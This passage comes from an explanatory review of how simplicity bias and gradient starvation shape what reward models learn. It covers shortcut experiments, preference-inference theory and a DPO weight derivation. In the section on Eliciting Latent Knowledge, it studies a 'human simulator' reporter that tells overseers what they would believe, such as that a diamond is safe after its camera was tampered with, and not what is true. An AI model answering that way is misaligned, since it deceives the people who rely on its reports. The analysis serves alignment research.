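Suppose two features both favor the chosen response in every training pair, and a linear reward model adds up their contributions to the score gap. The easier feature's contribution grows nine times as fast, which is what happens if its values are three times as large. Training then goes like this:

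1. The score gap starts at 0, so the model gives each choice a probability of 50%, and each pair produces a correction of strength 0.5.
2. Both contributions grow. When the gap reaches 3, the easier feature accounts for 2.7 of it and the harder one for 0.3.
3. The model now gives the observed choices a probability of 95%. The correction from each pair has shrunk to about 0.05, for both features.
4. The harder feature almost stops growing. Training for ten times as long raises its contribution only from 0.3 to 0.54. If it had been the only feature, its contribution would have reached 3 in that time.

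When the features disagree on a pair, the model from step 2 scores the wrong response 2.4 points higher and prefers it with 92% probability. The harder feature was just as reliable in training, but learning the easier one had removed most of the error that would have led the model to learn the harder one.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect, in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a formal definition for very wide networks. They break the training data into separate directions, or features, each with a strength s, and write z* for the trained network's response to a feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

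dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

Making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to feature 2. The proof assumes that the network is trained with logistic loss and weight decay, that the two features overlap slightly in the training examples, and that feature 1 is the stronger one.

They also produced the effect with two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout and a different optimizer did not change this. Penalizing large outputs instead of large weights restored the curved boundary. In their equations, this penalty removes the interaction between the features.

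Gradient starvation can also be useful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that if the dominant feature is still reliable once the network is deployed, starvation keeps the network from learning weaker features that might lead to overfitting.

### The MNIST–CIFAR experiments

In the worked example, the harder feature still had some influence, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a harder feature can have none.

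"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" measures a feature's complexity by the minimum number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, because positive examples lie on one side of zero and negative examples on the other. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, and a 7-slab feature needs six.

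In one dataset, each example had 50 features, one linear and 49 more complex 5-slab features, and any one of them was enough to classify every example correctly. To test which features a trained network used, the researchers randomized some of them by swapping in values from other examples, which breaks the link with the label. They then measured the network's AUC, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0.5 for chance. Randomizing the linear feature reduced the AUC to 0.50, but randomizing all 49 others left it at 1.00. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained on the same number of examples with the linear feature removed.

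The image version joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color images. One class had a zero with a car, and the other had a one with a truck. The researchers trained four standard image classifiers on 50,000 of these pairs. Randomizing the photographs left every classifier's AUC at 1.00, while randomizing the digits reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.53. Yet one of the four classifiers could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. The classifiers' confidence also stayed essentially the same when the photographs contradicted the digits, so checking it would not have revealed their reliance on the digits.

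In these experiments the simple feature was perfectly reliable, so relying on it did not reduce accuracy on familiar data. Shah and colleagues then made the linear feature correct only 95% of the time and combined it with 49 perfectly reliable 7-slab features. The networks still relied only on the linear feature. They reached 94% to 95% accuracy on test data from the same source, even with the best of 180 combinations of training settings. Their accuracy on the training data was higher, at 98.4% to 99.9%, because they had memorized most of the exceptions to the linear rule. They could have classified all of those exceptions correctly by using any one of the other 49 features.

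*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* reports in its appendices that the result was the same with three optimizers, four activation functions and several amounts of dropout. Combining up to ten networks in an ensemble did not help either. When the linear feature was correct only 75% of the time, the ensembles also scored 75%, because all the networks made the same mistakes.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the image experiment with smaller networks. Their predictions agreed with the digits about 99% of the time, and longer training did not reduce their reliance on the digits. Some bias toward the digits remained even when digits and photographs no longer matched perfectly in training. These experiments show how strong the bias can be, but they don't establish its usual strength, because a handwritten zero is far easier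 to recognize than a car and few natural datasets pair such an easy feature with such a hard one.

### Predictivity and availability

The number of cuts is only one thing that can make a feature easy to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) draws a more general distinction between a feature's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label by itself, and its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. The network relies on an available feature more than its predictivity justifies.

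The researchers mixed two correlated features into an input of 100 numbers so that they could vary how predictive a feature was separately from how available it was. The core feature predicted the correct class 90% of the time. The potential shortcut was no more predictive, but the researchers amplified it to make it more available. Because both features carry some information, even an ideal classifier might put some weight on the shortcut. The researchers therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's reliance on it.

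When the features were equally predictive, networks favored the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favored the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, they were clearly biased toward a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when it was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. The bias was stronger in deeper networks.

Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for when this happens in very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

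a × μ

where a is the feature's amplification and μ is its average distance from the decision boundary, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28. At 85% μ is 1.04, and at 60% it is 0.25. So the rule implies that an 85% feature beats a 90% one if it is at least 1.24 times as amplified, while a 60% feature needs to be about five times as amplified. The derivation simplifies the network considerably, and the difference between the features appears only in a ninth-order term. The rule is therefore better evidence about which feature wins than about how large the effect is.

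Linear models had little shortcut bias in the same experiments. The worked example of starvation also used a linear model, but both features in that example were always right. When the data contain enough exceptions, a linear model trained without weight decay eventually makes the same predictions no matter how much its inputs are amplified. A network with hidden layers can instead memorize the exceptions, as in the experiments by Shah and colleagues.

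The effect also appears in more natural images. Hermann and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, where the kind of bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell much more than an ideal classifier's would have. Accuracy improved when they made the background smaller or removed its color. These changes left the correlation between background and label the same, so the improvement is good evidence that availability matters in its own right.

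### Changing the activation function

The simplicity bias depends partly on the type of unit in a network, so changing the units can change which feature the network relies on. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) returned to the joined MNIST and CIFAR images, this time with ten classes, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* They replaced the activation function, the simple curve that each unit applies to its input, with a curve defined by about 50 adjustable points. They tuned one curve to help new networks learn from the photographs and another to help them learn from the digits. Then they kept each curve fixed and trained networks on images where both halves predicted the label.

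Networks with standard ReLU units relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photograph gave the answer. Networks trained on the same images, but with an activation function tuned for photographs, relied on the photographs much more. Shah and colleagues had seen no change when they switched between four standard activation functions, so those functions probably have similar biases.

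This is limited evidence for a practical remedy. The networks had a single hidden layer of 32 units, and their accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on data without the shortcut. With enough further training, they went back to relying mainly on the digits. The method also needs validation images where the correlation is broken, so someone must already know about the shortcut. But the results show that developers can adjust which features a network prefers.

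### Data, training time and architecture

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) tested how the amount of data and training affects which features a network learns. Each feature was a string of d bits, and its value was the parity of a hidden half of the bits. Longer strings make the feature less available, and added noise makes it less predictive. The study compared small transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks of fully connected layers.

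The table shows a transformer's accuracy on a single noise-free feature of 18 bits, where chance is 50%. The fixed budget limited training to 10,000 steps, and the scaled budget limited it to about 320 passes through the dataset, whatever its size.

| Training examples | Fixed budget: training accuracy | Fixed budget: test accuracy | Scaled budget: training accuracy | Scaled budget: test accuracy |
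|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and the fixed training budget, the transformer memorized the data without learning the rule. With 80,000 examples and the same budget, it learned nothing, but it learned the rule perfectly when trained on them for long enough. More data may therefore fail to teach a complex feature because training ends too soon.

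Paren also combined features that differed in predictivity and availability. In one experiment, Paren paired an 8-bit feature that was right 85% of the time with a second feature and varied the second feature's length and reliability. With 80,000 or more examples, both kinds of network learned to use the more predictive feature in every case, though the transformer needed the scaled budget. This fits the compression account of Marty and colleagues. But more data helps only if it includes examples where the shortcut is wrong.

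A harder dataset contained five short features that were each right 60% of the time and one longer feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both the MLPs and the transformers reached about 99.9% accuracy on the training data. But when the longer feature had ten or more bits, they mostly failed to use it and seem to have memorized the examples instead. When an unlimited supply of new examples made memorizing impossible, the MLPs improved but the transformers often did worse.

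Overall, the transformers handled noise better than the MLPs did, but handled complex features worse. Reward models are transformers trained on noisy labels, so both tendencies could matter for them. However, the differences may not be due to architecture alone, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs and different training settings. All the networks were also small and started from random weights, and parity is an unusually hard feature to learn.

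### From classifiers to reward models

None of these studies trained a reward model, but gradient starvation should carry over to reward models because their loss has the same form. The logistic loss that Pezeshki and colleagues analyze becomes the Bradley–Terry loss when the difference between two scores replaces the network's output. A reward model that ranks a pair confidently because of length therefore learns little else from that pair.

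Noisy labels probably make this worse. In the earlier made-up example, the correct answer was the longer one in 90 of 100 pairs. If one label in five is flipped, the rule "prefer the longer answer" disagrees with the label on 26 pairs. Eight of these are evidence that correctness matters, and the other 18 are labeling mistakes. Once the model has learned the length rule, all 26 pairs produce large corrections, most of which come from the mistakes. A network that can memorize the 26 pairs may do so without learning anything about correctness.

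It is much less clear whether reward models would ignore a harder feature completely, as the classifiers did. Those classifiers started from random weights and could pass through their data hundreds of times, while a reward model's base model may already represent the harder feature. An experiment in the appendices of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* suggests that already representing it helps. Networks trained first on 7-slab features alone, then on data that also contained a linear feature, kept using the 7-slab features but began to use the linear one as well. When the researchers mixed the pretrained weights equally with random ones before the second stage, the networks relied mainly or entirely on the linear feature. Pretraining does not protect completely, since Hermann and colleagues found that image classifiers pretrained on a large dataset also relied too much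 on backgrounds.

A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores may be using length appropriately, since length can carry real information. It has taken a shortcut if it relies on length more than an ideal learner would given the same labels, and even then, simplicity may not be the reason. To show that availability is responsible, researchers would have to change how easily the model can detect length while keeping the comparisons the same, as Hermann and colleagues did with the backgrounds of the bird pictures. Researchers can't shorten an answer without changing it, but they could train reward models on the same comparisons from base models that encode length more or less clearly.

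## Is the intended preference the simplest function that fits?

In the shortcut experiments, researchers deliberately paired a hard feature with an easier one, and the networks' bias toward the easier one did harm. The same bias would help if the function people intended were itself the simplest one that fits the data. The hopeful argument has two premises:

1. Training finds the simplest function that fits the comparisons.
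2. The intended preference is the simplest function that fits the comparisons.

If both are true, training recovers the intended preference.

The forum post *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?* gives an early version of this argument. Its author imagines asking a future voice assistant for a story. The assistant could copy one from the internet or kidnap a great writer and force them to write one. Copying takes far fewer words to describe, so a network biased toward short descriptions should prefer it. The author admits that this is hard to make precise, since the length of a description depends on the language. A commenter objected that building a new agent to do a task can be simple even when describing what that agent would do is complicated. The author replied that a short description of such an agent is already a short program for the task. That is true, but it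 supports the objection, because if "build an agent that gets a story" is a short program, a preference for short programs does not rule out the kidnapping.

The premise about training is only roughly right. Networks favor simple functions but don't always find the simplest. Human labels also contradict each other, so "fits" has to mean a good trade-off between simplicity and errors. Both premises must also use the same measure of simplicity, since a rule like "prefer the correct sum" is simple by one measure and complex by another. Even if training worked exactly as the argument requires, there are several reasons to doubt that the simplest function that fits is the intended one.

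### Separating goals from mistakes

People's choices depend on what they want and on the mistakes they make, so a learner has to separate the two to recover what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a learner cannot do this just by favoring simple explanations, even if it knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

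They describe a person with two objects. The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into behavior, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and errors. The learner looks for a pair that reproduces the person's behavior π:

p(R) = π

Many pairs do. Suppose an annotator picks the correct answer when both answers are short, and the longer answer when both are long. At least four accounts fit these choices:

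| What the annotator wants | How the annotator chooses |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | Picks the more wanted answer, except that long pairs trigger a habit of picking the longer one |
| Incorrect answers | Picks the less wanted answer, except that long pairs trigger a habit of picking the longer one |
| Correct answers in short pairs, longer answers in long pairs | Always picks the more wanted answer |
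| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed rule: correct if short, longer if long |

The account on which the annotator wants incorrect answers comes from a general trick. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p that treats every reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

For example, let R give 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one. A rational planner picks the correct answer because it has the higher reward. Under −R, the correct answer gets −1 and the incorrect one gets 0. An anti-rational planner also picks the correct answer, because it now has the lower reward. The two pairs behave identically in every situation, so no observation can distinguish them.

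Simplicity doesn't distinguish the two pairs either. Turning one into the other takes two minus signs, which add only a few bits to a program. Those bits don't necessarily count against the perverse account, because each pair is the other with both parts negated, and which one is slightly shorter depends on the programming language.

The last two accounts in the table pose a different problem. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. A few lines of code can turn a description of the behavior into "wants exactly what they choose" or "wants nothing and follows a rule", so both accounts are about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

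Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the realistic account is more complex than these, because it has to specify how large each human bias is in each situation. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would need to include that difference and many others like it. To support the conjecture, they cite evidence that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. They conclude that any particular account contains information beyond the behavior it explains.

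The mistake could be serious. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever an AI does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behavior would make the AI's loss at least half the maximum possible.

People nevertheless work out what others want all the time, and they often reach the same answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can derive them from observed behavior alone.

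### Does the theorem apply to reward models?

One objection to the theorem is that, by the same argument, Occam's razor should fail in physics, where it seems to work well. A physicist explains events by combining laws with starting conditions, and somebody could invert both so that the changes cancel. Occam's razor does fail in physics in this sense, but the failure is harmless because both versions give the same predictions, and predictions are all the physicist needs. The choice matters for preferences, because an AI that acts on R would do the opposite of one that acts on −R. Another forum post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, draws the same distinction between describing people in terms of goals to predict them and doing so to find out what they want. It notes that a description can be good for one purpose and not the other.

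A second objection is that the conjecture may be wrong. If human brains really do combine something like goals with something like biases, the shortest program for human behavior may contain the realistic account. This is possible, but it would only make the realistic account as simple as the other accounts, so a learner would still need some other reason to choose it.

For reward models, the normative assumption comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that annotators tend to choose the response they value more, and that their mistakes are random and more common when the two values are close. This rules out the annotator who wants incorrect answers, but it doesn't allow for systematic mistakes. A reward model that fits the choices in the table will therefore represent the annotator as wanting longer answers in long pairs, even if the annotator would be embarrassed to learn of the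 habit. So the part of the theorem that matters most here is the ease of reading every habit as a preference, rather than the reversal of sign.

### Reporting what is true or predicting what people would say

Annotators can also be wrong because they lack information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, examines this problem. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI takes certain actions. Some plans would lead to a picture of a safe diamond only because somebody had tampered with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to forecast this picture correctly, so the developers train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still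 in the room?"

The developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer. At least two reporters would get all of these right:

- A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and converts that into an answer.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe. The post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that the human simulator reasons its way to an answer much as a human would, and that this may be simpler than finding the right way to extract the answer from the predictor. The simulator does not need a goal of pleasing people to do this.

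With a large enough predictor, the human simulator could be simpler than the direct translator, even though it has to contain a model of everything a person uses to interpret the video and the direct translator only has to map a few human concepts to the predictor's state. The size of the human model is fixed, while the translation can become more complex as the predictor does. Finding the diamond may be easy if the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, but if it represents molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer can make the translation longer.

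Christiano and colleagues also considered other measures of simplicity. A penalty on computation might favor the translator, because it can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to redo a person's reasoning for every question. They found this more promising than a penalty on complexity, but it still fails if the training questions need only easy reasoning, because translating from a huge predictor could then take longer than simulating a person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or depend closely on the predictor's state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

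These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails, so their examples show that simplicity can lead to dishonest answers, but not that it usually does. The group was not pessimistic about the wider problem, and Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

Similarly, a reward model can score an answer by whether it is correct, to the extent that its base model represents correctness, or by whether it would look correct to an annotator. The two scores agree on easy questions but differ on questions that annotators can't check, which is where people would most like help.

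### When the best fit includes the mistake

The discussion so far has assumed that the two reporters fit the training data equally well. Christiano and colleagues note that if people make mistakes in labeling, the human simulator fits better, because it copies the mistakes. The intended preference is then not the best fit, and training could select it only if complexity is penalized.

The earlier compression account indicates roughly how strong that penalty would have to be. Suppose annotators choose the wrong answer in 5% of pairs for a predictable reason, such as a confident tone, and otherwise label perfectly. A learner that uses the intended preference has to record which pairs are exceptions, which takes about 0.29 bits per pair, or about 2,900 bits over 10,000 pairs. If describing the annotators' bias toward confident answers takes fewer bits than that, the shortest overall description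 includes the bias.

More data makes this worse because the labels favor the rule that includes the annotators' mistake. In the earlier example of length and correctness, the labels favored correctness, so more comparisons eventually favored the correctness rule. With 100,000 pairs here, even a 28,000-bit description of the annotators' weakness would be worth including.

Random noise offers some protection against learning predictable mistakes. If one label in five is also flipped at random, the predictable mistakes are harder to distinguish from the random ones. Modeling the predictable mistakes then saves only about 0.056 bits per pair, or 560 bits over 10,000 pairs, so a learner that favors short descriptions may take longer to learn them. This would not help with a very simple mistake such as "longer is better", which takes few bits to describe in almost any representation.

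### How complex are human values?

Many writers on AI safety believe that human values are complex, meaning that no short description captures what people care about. Armstrong and Mindermann cite arguments for this by Marvin Minsky, Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, drawn from computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and economics. One reason to think so is that evolution shaped human motives as a collection of separate heuristics, each useful in some situation, rather than as a single principle.

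This does not directly refute the hopeful argument, which requires the intended preference to be the simplest function that fits the comparisons. Even a very complex function can meet that requirement if the comparisons rule out everything simpler. But ruling out that much may take more information than the comparisons contain. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information about the annotator's preferences, or at most 0.28 bits if one label in five is flipped at random. At that noise level, a dataset of 40,000 comparisons, about the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, contains at most about 11,000 bits. If describing human values from scratch took a million bits (an arbitrary figure), the comparisons could supply only about 1% of the description.

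One reply is that a complex result can come from a simple source. The chess program AlphaZero learned from a reward that fits in one line (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw), but its learned judgments of which positions are good contain vastly more information. Adult human values might also grow out of fairly simple innate drives plus a great deal of experience, so a learner with access to similar experience might need to be told much less. However, the simple rule has to be the right one. Reversing the sign of AlphaZero's reward would be a one-character edit, but it would change nearly all of the program's judgments.

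A reward model also starts from a base model trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value, so the complexity that matters is the number of bits needed to specify human values given that base model, not from scratch.

### Pointing to something the model already represents

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) distinguishes learning human values from pointing to them. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, since it could predict everything they do. But using it to pursue those values would require specifying which pattern of molecules represents them, and that is the hard part.

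A simulation of every molecule in a forest likewise contains trees, but nothing in it is labeled "tree". In contrast, many neural networks trained to predict or generate images have a single unit or direction in their internal state that corresponds to trees, although nobody specified what a tree is.

Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps only the information about a thing that matters far away from it. A tree's presence and species have predictable effects on things a hundred meters away, but the exact position of each molecule in its trunk does not. A network with limited capacity does better by storing the summary, so many different networks should arrive at the same one. Trees are complex and messy products of evolution, but the concept is still easy to point to. Wentworth expects human values to be similar, as part of the information that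 the concept "human" summarizes.

If so, a reward model may have very little left to learn. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, which fewer than 100 noisy comparisons could in principle provide. Describing a million-bit preference from scratch would take millions of comparisons.

But pretraining also makes the rival functions easy to specify. A language model that predicts human writing has to model what people would say, approve of or find convincing, so "what an annotator would choose" may be about as easy to specify as "what people value". Wentworth recognizes this danger, and argues that the training data would have to be good enough for the network to learn that human values help predict the labels, but bad enough that it can't learn how people actually produced them.

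The figures above show how such a window could arise. Suppose the annotators make predictable mistakes in 5% of pairs, one label in five is flipped at random, and pointing to a model of the annotators takes 100 more bits than pointing to human values. An ideal compressor could find human values after about 70 comparisons at the earliest, and would switch to modeling the annotators after about 1,800. Without the random flips, it would switch after about 350. The 100-bit figure is arbitrary, and gradient descent is not an ideal compressor, but preference datasets with tens of thousands of pairs could easily be past the end of the window. Wentworth notes that the window may not exist.

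Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of networks trained for prediction would represent human values in a simple way. If they did, he put the chance that further training would use this representation at 10% to 20%. He put the chance of the whole path working in the short term at about 10%. He expected most training objectives to be too poor. Developers could try many objectives and keep those that seem to work, but this would also select systems that only appear to work.

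Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed the evidence for the wider theory in *Natural Abstractions*. They agreed that most possible abstractions are useless and that no reasonable learner would acquire them. People can often learn a new concept from one or two examples, which suggests that they already divide up the world in similar ways. AlphaZero also acquired some of the concepts that human chess players use. But they found few direct experiments on the theory, and no theorem yet implied that different learners converge on the same abstractions or that these abstractions form a distinct set instead of blending into each other. Related work on neural networks found that image classifiers often learn similar features, but some features appear in only one network. Copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their training run generalized differently on later tasks.

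A network that represents the things people care about may still not represent how much they care about each. It could have clear concepts of honesty and kindness without any single concept of how people trade one off against the other. Comparisons between chatbot responses often depend on such trade-offs. If the base model doesn't already represent the right balance, the reward model has to learn it from the comparisons.

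### When noise makes the best predictor too simple

A simplicity bias can also lead a network away from the true function when the inputs contain errors. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues studied this by computing labels from strings of random bits, then flipping each bit with probability p. They trained the network on the noisy strings with the original labels, then tested it on clean strings to see whether it had learned the true function.

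The rule that best predicts labels from noisy strings may differ from the true function. For example, suppose the true function outputs 1 only for the three-bit string 111, and noise flips each bit with probability 30% before the network sees the string. When the network sees 111, the chance that the original string was also 111 is 0.7³, or about 34%, so the label is more likely to be 0. The chance is even lower when the network sees any other string. The best predictor therefore always answers 0, which is simpler than the true function but wrong about 111.

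For large random functions, Peters and colleagues derived how much simpler the best predictor is on average. Flipping one bit of the input changes the output of a random function half the time. For the best predictor, the proportion is approximately

(1/π) × arccos[2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)]

(here π is the number 3.14…). This gives 43% when p is 10%, 34% when p is 20%, and 24% when p is 30%.

Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because the true function is also the best predictor on noisy data. Transformers did well on these functions. On several majority tasks, the median of 300 transformers was more accurate than the best of 300 LSTMs. A researcher who tested only these standard functions would conclude that transformers cope well with noisy inputs.

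The results were different for 3,200 random functions that depended on only some of ten input bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on new noisy strings and overfitted very little, but they generally failed on clean strings, especially when the best predictor was much simpler than the true function. This does not by itself show that a simplicity bias was responsible, because in those cases the best predictor was usually more accurate than the true function on the noisy data, so any good learner would have chosen it.

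To separate the two explanations, Peters and colleagues searched for a function where the simple predictor had almost no advantage in accuracy. They used one that outputs 1 when exactly three or four of eight particular bits are ones. With 20% of the bits flipped, the true function and a much less sensitive one predict the noisy labels about equally well. The transformers learned the less sensitive one. The LSTMs also failed to learn the true function, but because they memorized the training data. When the researchers added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the true function, but only for a narrow range of strengths of that term. The added term did not work on another function where the simple predictor was much more accurate.

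This is good evidence that a simplicity bias can lead training to the wrong one of two functions that fit equally well. It is only an analogy for human labels, because the inputs in these experiments were noisy, whereas the usual worry about annotators is that their labels are noisy. Flipping fewer than half of the labels at random leaves the best prediction for each input unchanged. So with enough data, random label noise does not make a simpler function the best one, though it does increase the amount of data needed to find a complex one.

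A closer match would be an annotator who skims a response, misses a "not", and so judges a slightly different text from the one the reward model receives. In the bit-string setting, this is mathematically the same as noise in the inputs, since it makes no difference whether the network or the annotator sees the altered copy. The best predictor of such an annotator's choices would give too little weight to details that are easy to miss. But in the experiments, the best predictor was usually the true function when the flip rate was below about 10%. The noise also affected each bit independently, while people are likely to misread related parts of a response together, and Peters and colleagues warn that correlated errors can reverse the effect on simplicity.

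### Human learners also prefer simple explanations

People judge unlabeled cases by generalizing from what they already think. If reward models generalized the same way, the function that is simplest for the network would tend to be the one people had in mind.

Neural networks learn simple statistics before complex ones, and there is some evidence that people also start with simple explanations. In one experiment, participants learning to predict a sequence of events relied at first on a simple model that used only the most recent event. With practice, their predictions came closer to those of an ideal observer with full knowledge of the task, though how quickly and how much they changed varied from person to person.

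Psychologists can also measure people's biases with a method called iterated learning. One participant learns a category from examples and then labels new ones, and those labels become the next participant's examples. In theory, if people learn by combining evidence with prior expectations, the original examples should matter less at each step, until the answers mainly reflect those expectations.

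Any learner that generalizes well must have some preference for simple explanations, so it is not surprising that people and networks share one. We can infer little from this about which explanations each of them finds simple. Young children tend to extend a new word to objects of the same shape, while standard image classifiers trained on a large collection of photographs tend to rely on texture. When researchers trained the same type of network on altered pictures in which texture was no longer informative, it learned to use shape, so the difference came at least partly from the data.

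A person and a network can therefore learn different rules even if each learns the simplest one it can find. Researchers could measure how often this happens with preferences by giving people and reward models the same small set of comparisons, then checking how often they disagree on pairs that the set doesn't settle.

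## How preference training gives weight to correlated features

A reward model can favor both correct answers and long answers, so it often matters how much weight it gives to each. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for these weights in a simple kind of policy. It concludes that preference training puts weight on spurious features even when people's preferences don't depend on them, and that more data of the same kind does not remove this weight. The formula is sound, but the conclusion needs an extra condition, because the formula gives spurious features zero weight if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model using only core features and the trained model can read those features accurately.

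### The weights at equilibrium

The derivation uses a log-linear policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ). Here φ is a list of the response's features, such as correctness and length, and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. Training can change the weights but not the features. For each pair, let Δφ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The DPO loss is then

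loss = −log σ(β θ·Δφ)

where θ now stands for the change in the weights from the reference policy. This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. With β = 1 and a reference of zero, it is also the Bradley–Terry loss for a linear reward model, so the result covers explicit reward models with fixed features too.

Each pair moves the weights in the direction of Δφ, with a strength proportional to 1 − σ(β θ·Δφ). At the start this factor is ½ for every pair, so the first step moves the weights in the direction of

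μ = average of Δφ

If the chosen responses are longer on average, the weight on length starts to rise immediately, whatever the reason for the difference.

To find where the weights end up, Moya and colleagues assume that the scaled score gaps z = β θ·Δφ stay small, and replace 1 − σ(z) with ½ − z/4. The error is below 0.02 for gaps up to 1 and below 0.12 for gaps up to 2. The average gradient becomes

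−(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σθ

where Σ is the matrix of average products of feature differences, which records how the features vary together. The weights stop changing when the gradient is zero:

Σθ = (2/β) μ

Least-squares regression leads to equations of the same form. Splitting them into core features (c) and spurious features (s) gives

Σcc θc + Σcs θs = (2/β) μc

Σsc θc + Σss θs = (2/β) μs

With one feature of each kind, both scaled to a mean square of 1 and with correlation ρ, the solution for the spurious weight is

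θs = (2/β) × (μs − ρμc) / (1 − ρ²)

Moya and colleagues identify two sources of spurious weight in the general version of this formula. The first, mean spurious bias, is the μs term, which is positive when chosen responses have more of the feature on average. The second, correlation leakage, is the −ρμc term, which comes from the correlation with the core feature. When that correlation is positive and correct answers tend to win, this term lowers the weight on length, even though the word "leakage" suggests that weight spills over from correctness to length.

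The table shows the weights for β = 1 and a correlation of 0.6, where the chosen response scores on average 0.10 higher on correctness than the rejected one.

| Average lead in length | Weight on correctness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.06 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.31 | −0.19 |

If chosen responses are longer than rejected ones by 0.06 on average, the correlation between length and correctness explains the whole difference, so the model gives length no weight of its own. If the two are equally long on average, annotators must be penalizing length, because better answers tend to be longer. The model then learns to penalize it too.

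The paper's main theorem states that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if μs or Σsc is nonzero. According to the appendix, this means the weight can be zero only if the two terms cancel exactly, which happens on a set of zero volume among all possible values of μ and Σ.

### Why more data might not help

Sample size does not appear in the formula. More pairs from the same source give better estimates of μ and Σ, so the learned weights get closer to the values the formula gives. Moya and colleagues therefore divide a policy's shortfall in use into estimation error and shift error. The estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. The shift error remains however many pairs are added, because it comes from applying weights that are best for the training distribution to a different one. Reducing it takes a different kind of data, such as the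 tied pairs they propose.

A spurious weight does no harm if the feature behaves the same way in use as in training. When only the spurious feature's statistics change, the objective changes by approximately

(β/2) θs × (μs in use − μs in training)

If the feature's average lead falls to zero, it no longer consistently favors better or worse responses, but it still adds noise to the scores. If the lead reverses, the feature counts against better responses as much as it once counted for them.

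An experiment tested the prediction using a linear model with five core and five spurious features and a spurious correlation of 0.75. Each run used between 200 and 50,000 training pairs and was repeated 20 times. The test sets were 20,000 familiar pairs and 20,000 pairs in which the spurious features had flipped sign. As the training set grew, accuracy rose slightly on the familiar pairs but leveled off just below chance on the flipped pairs. The estimation error kept falling at the expected rate, while the overall shortfall approached a floor.

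### When the two terms cancel

The theorem assumes that μ and Σ can take any values independently, but in preference data, annotators' choices tie μ to Σ by determining which response counts as chosen.

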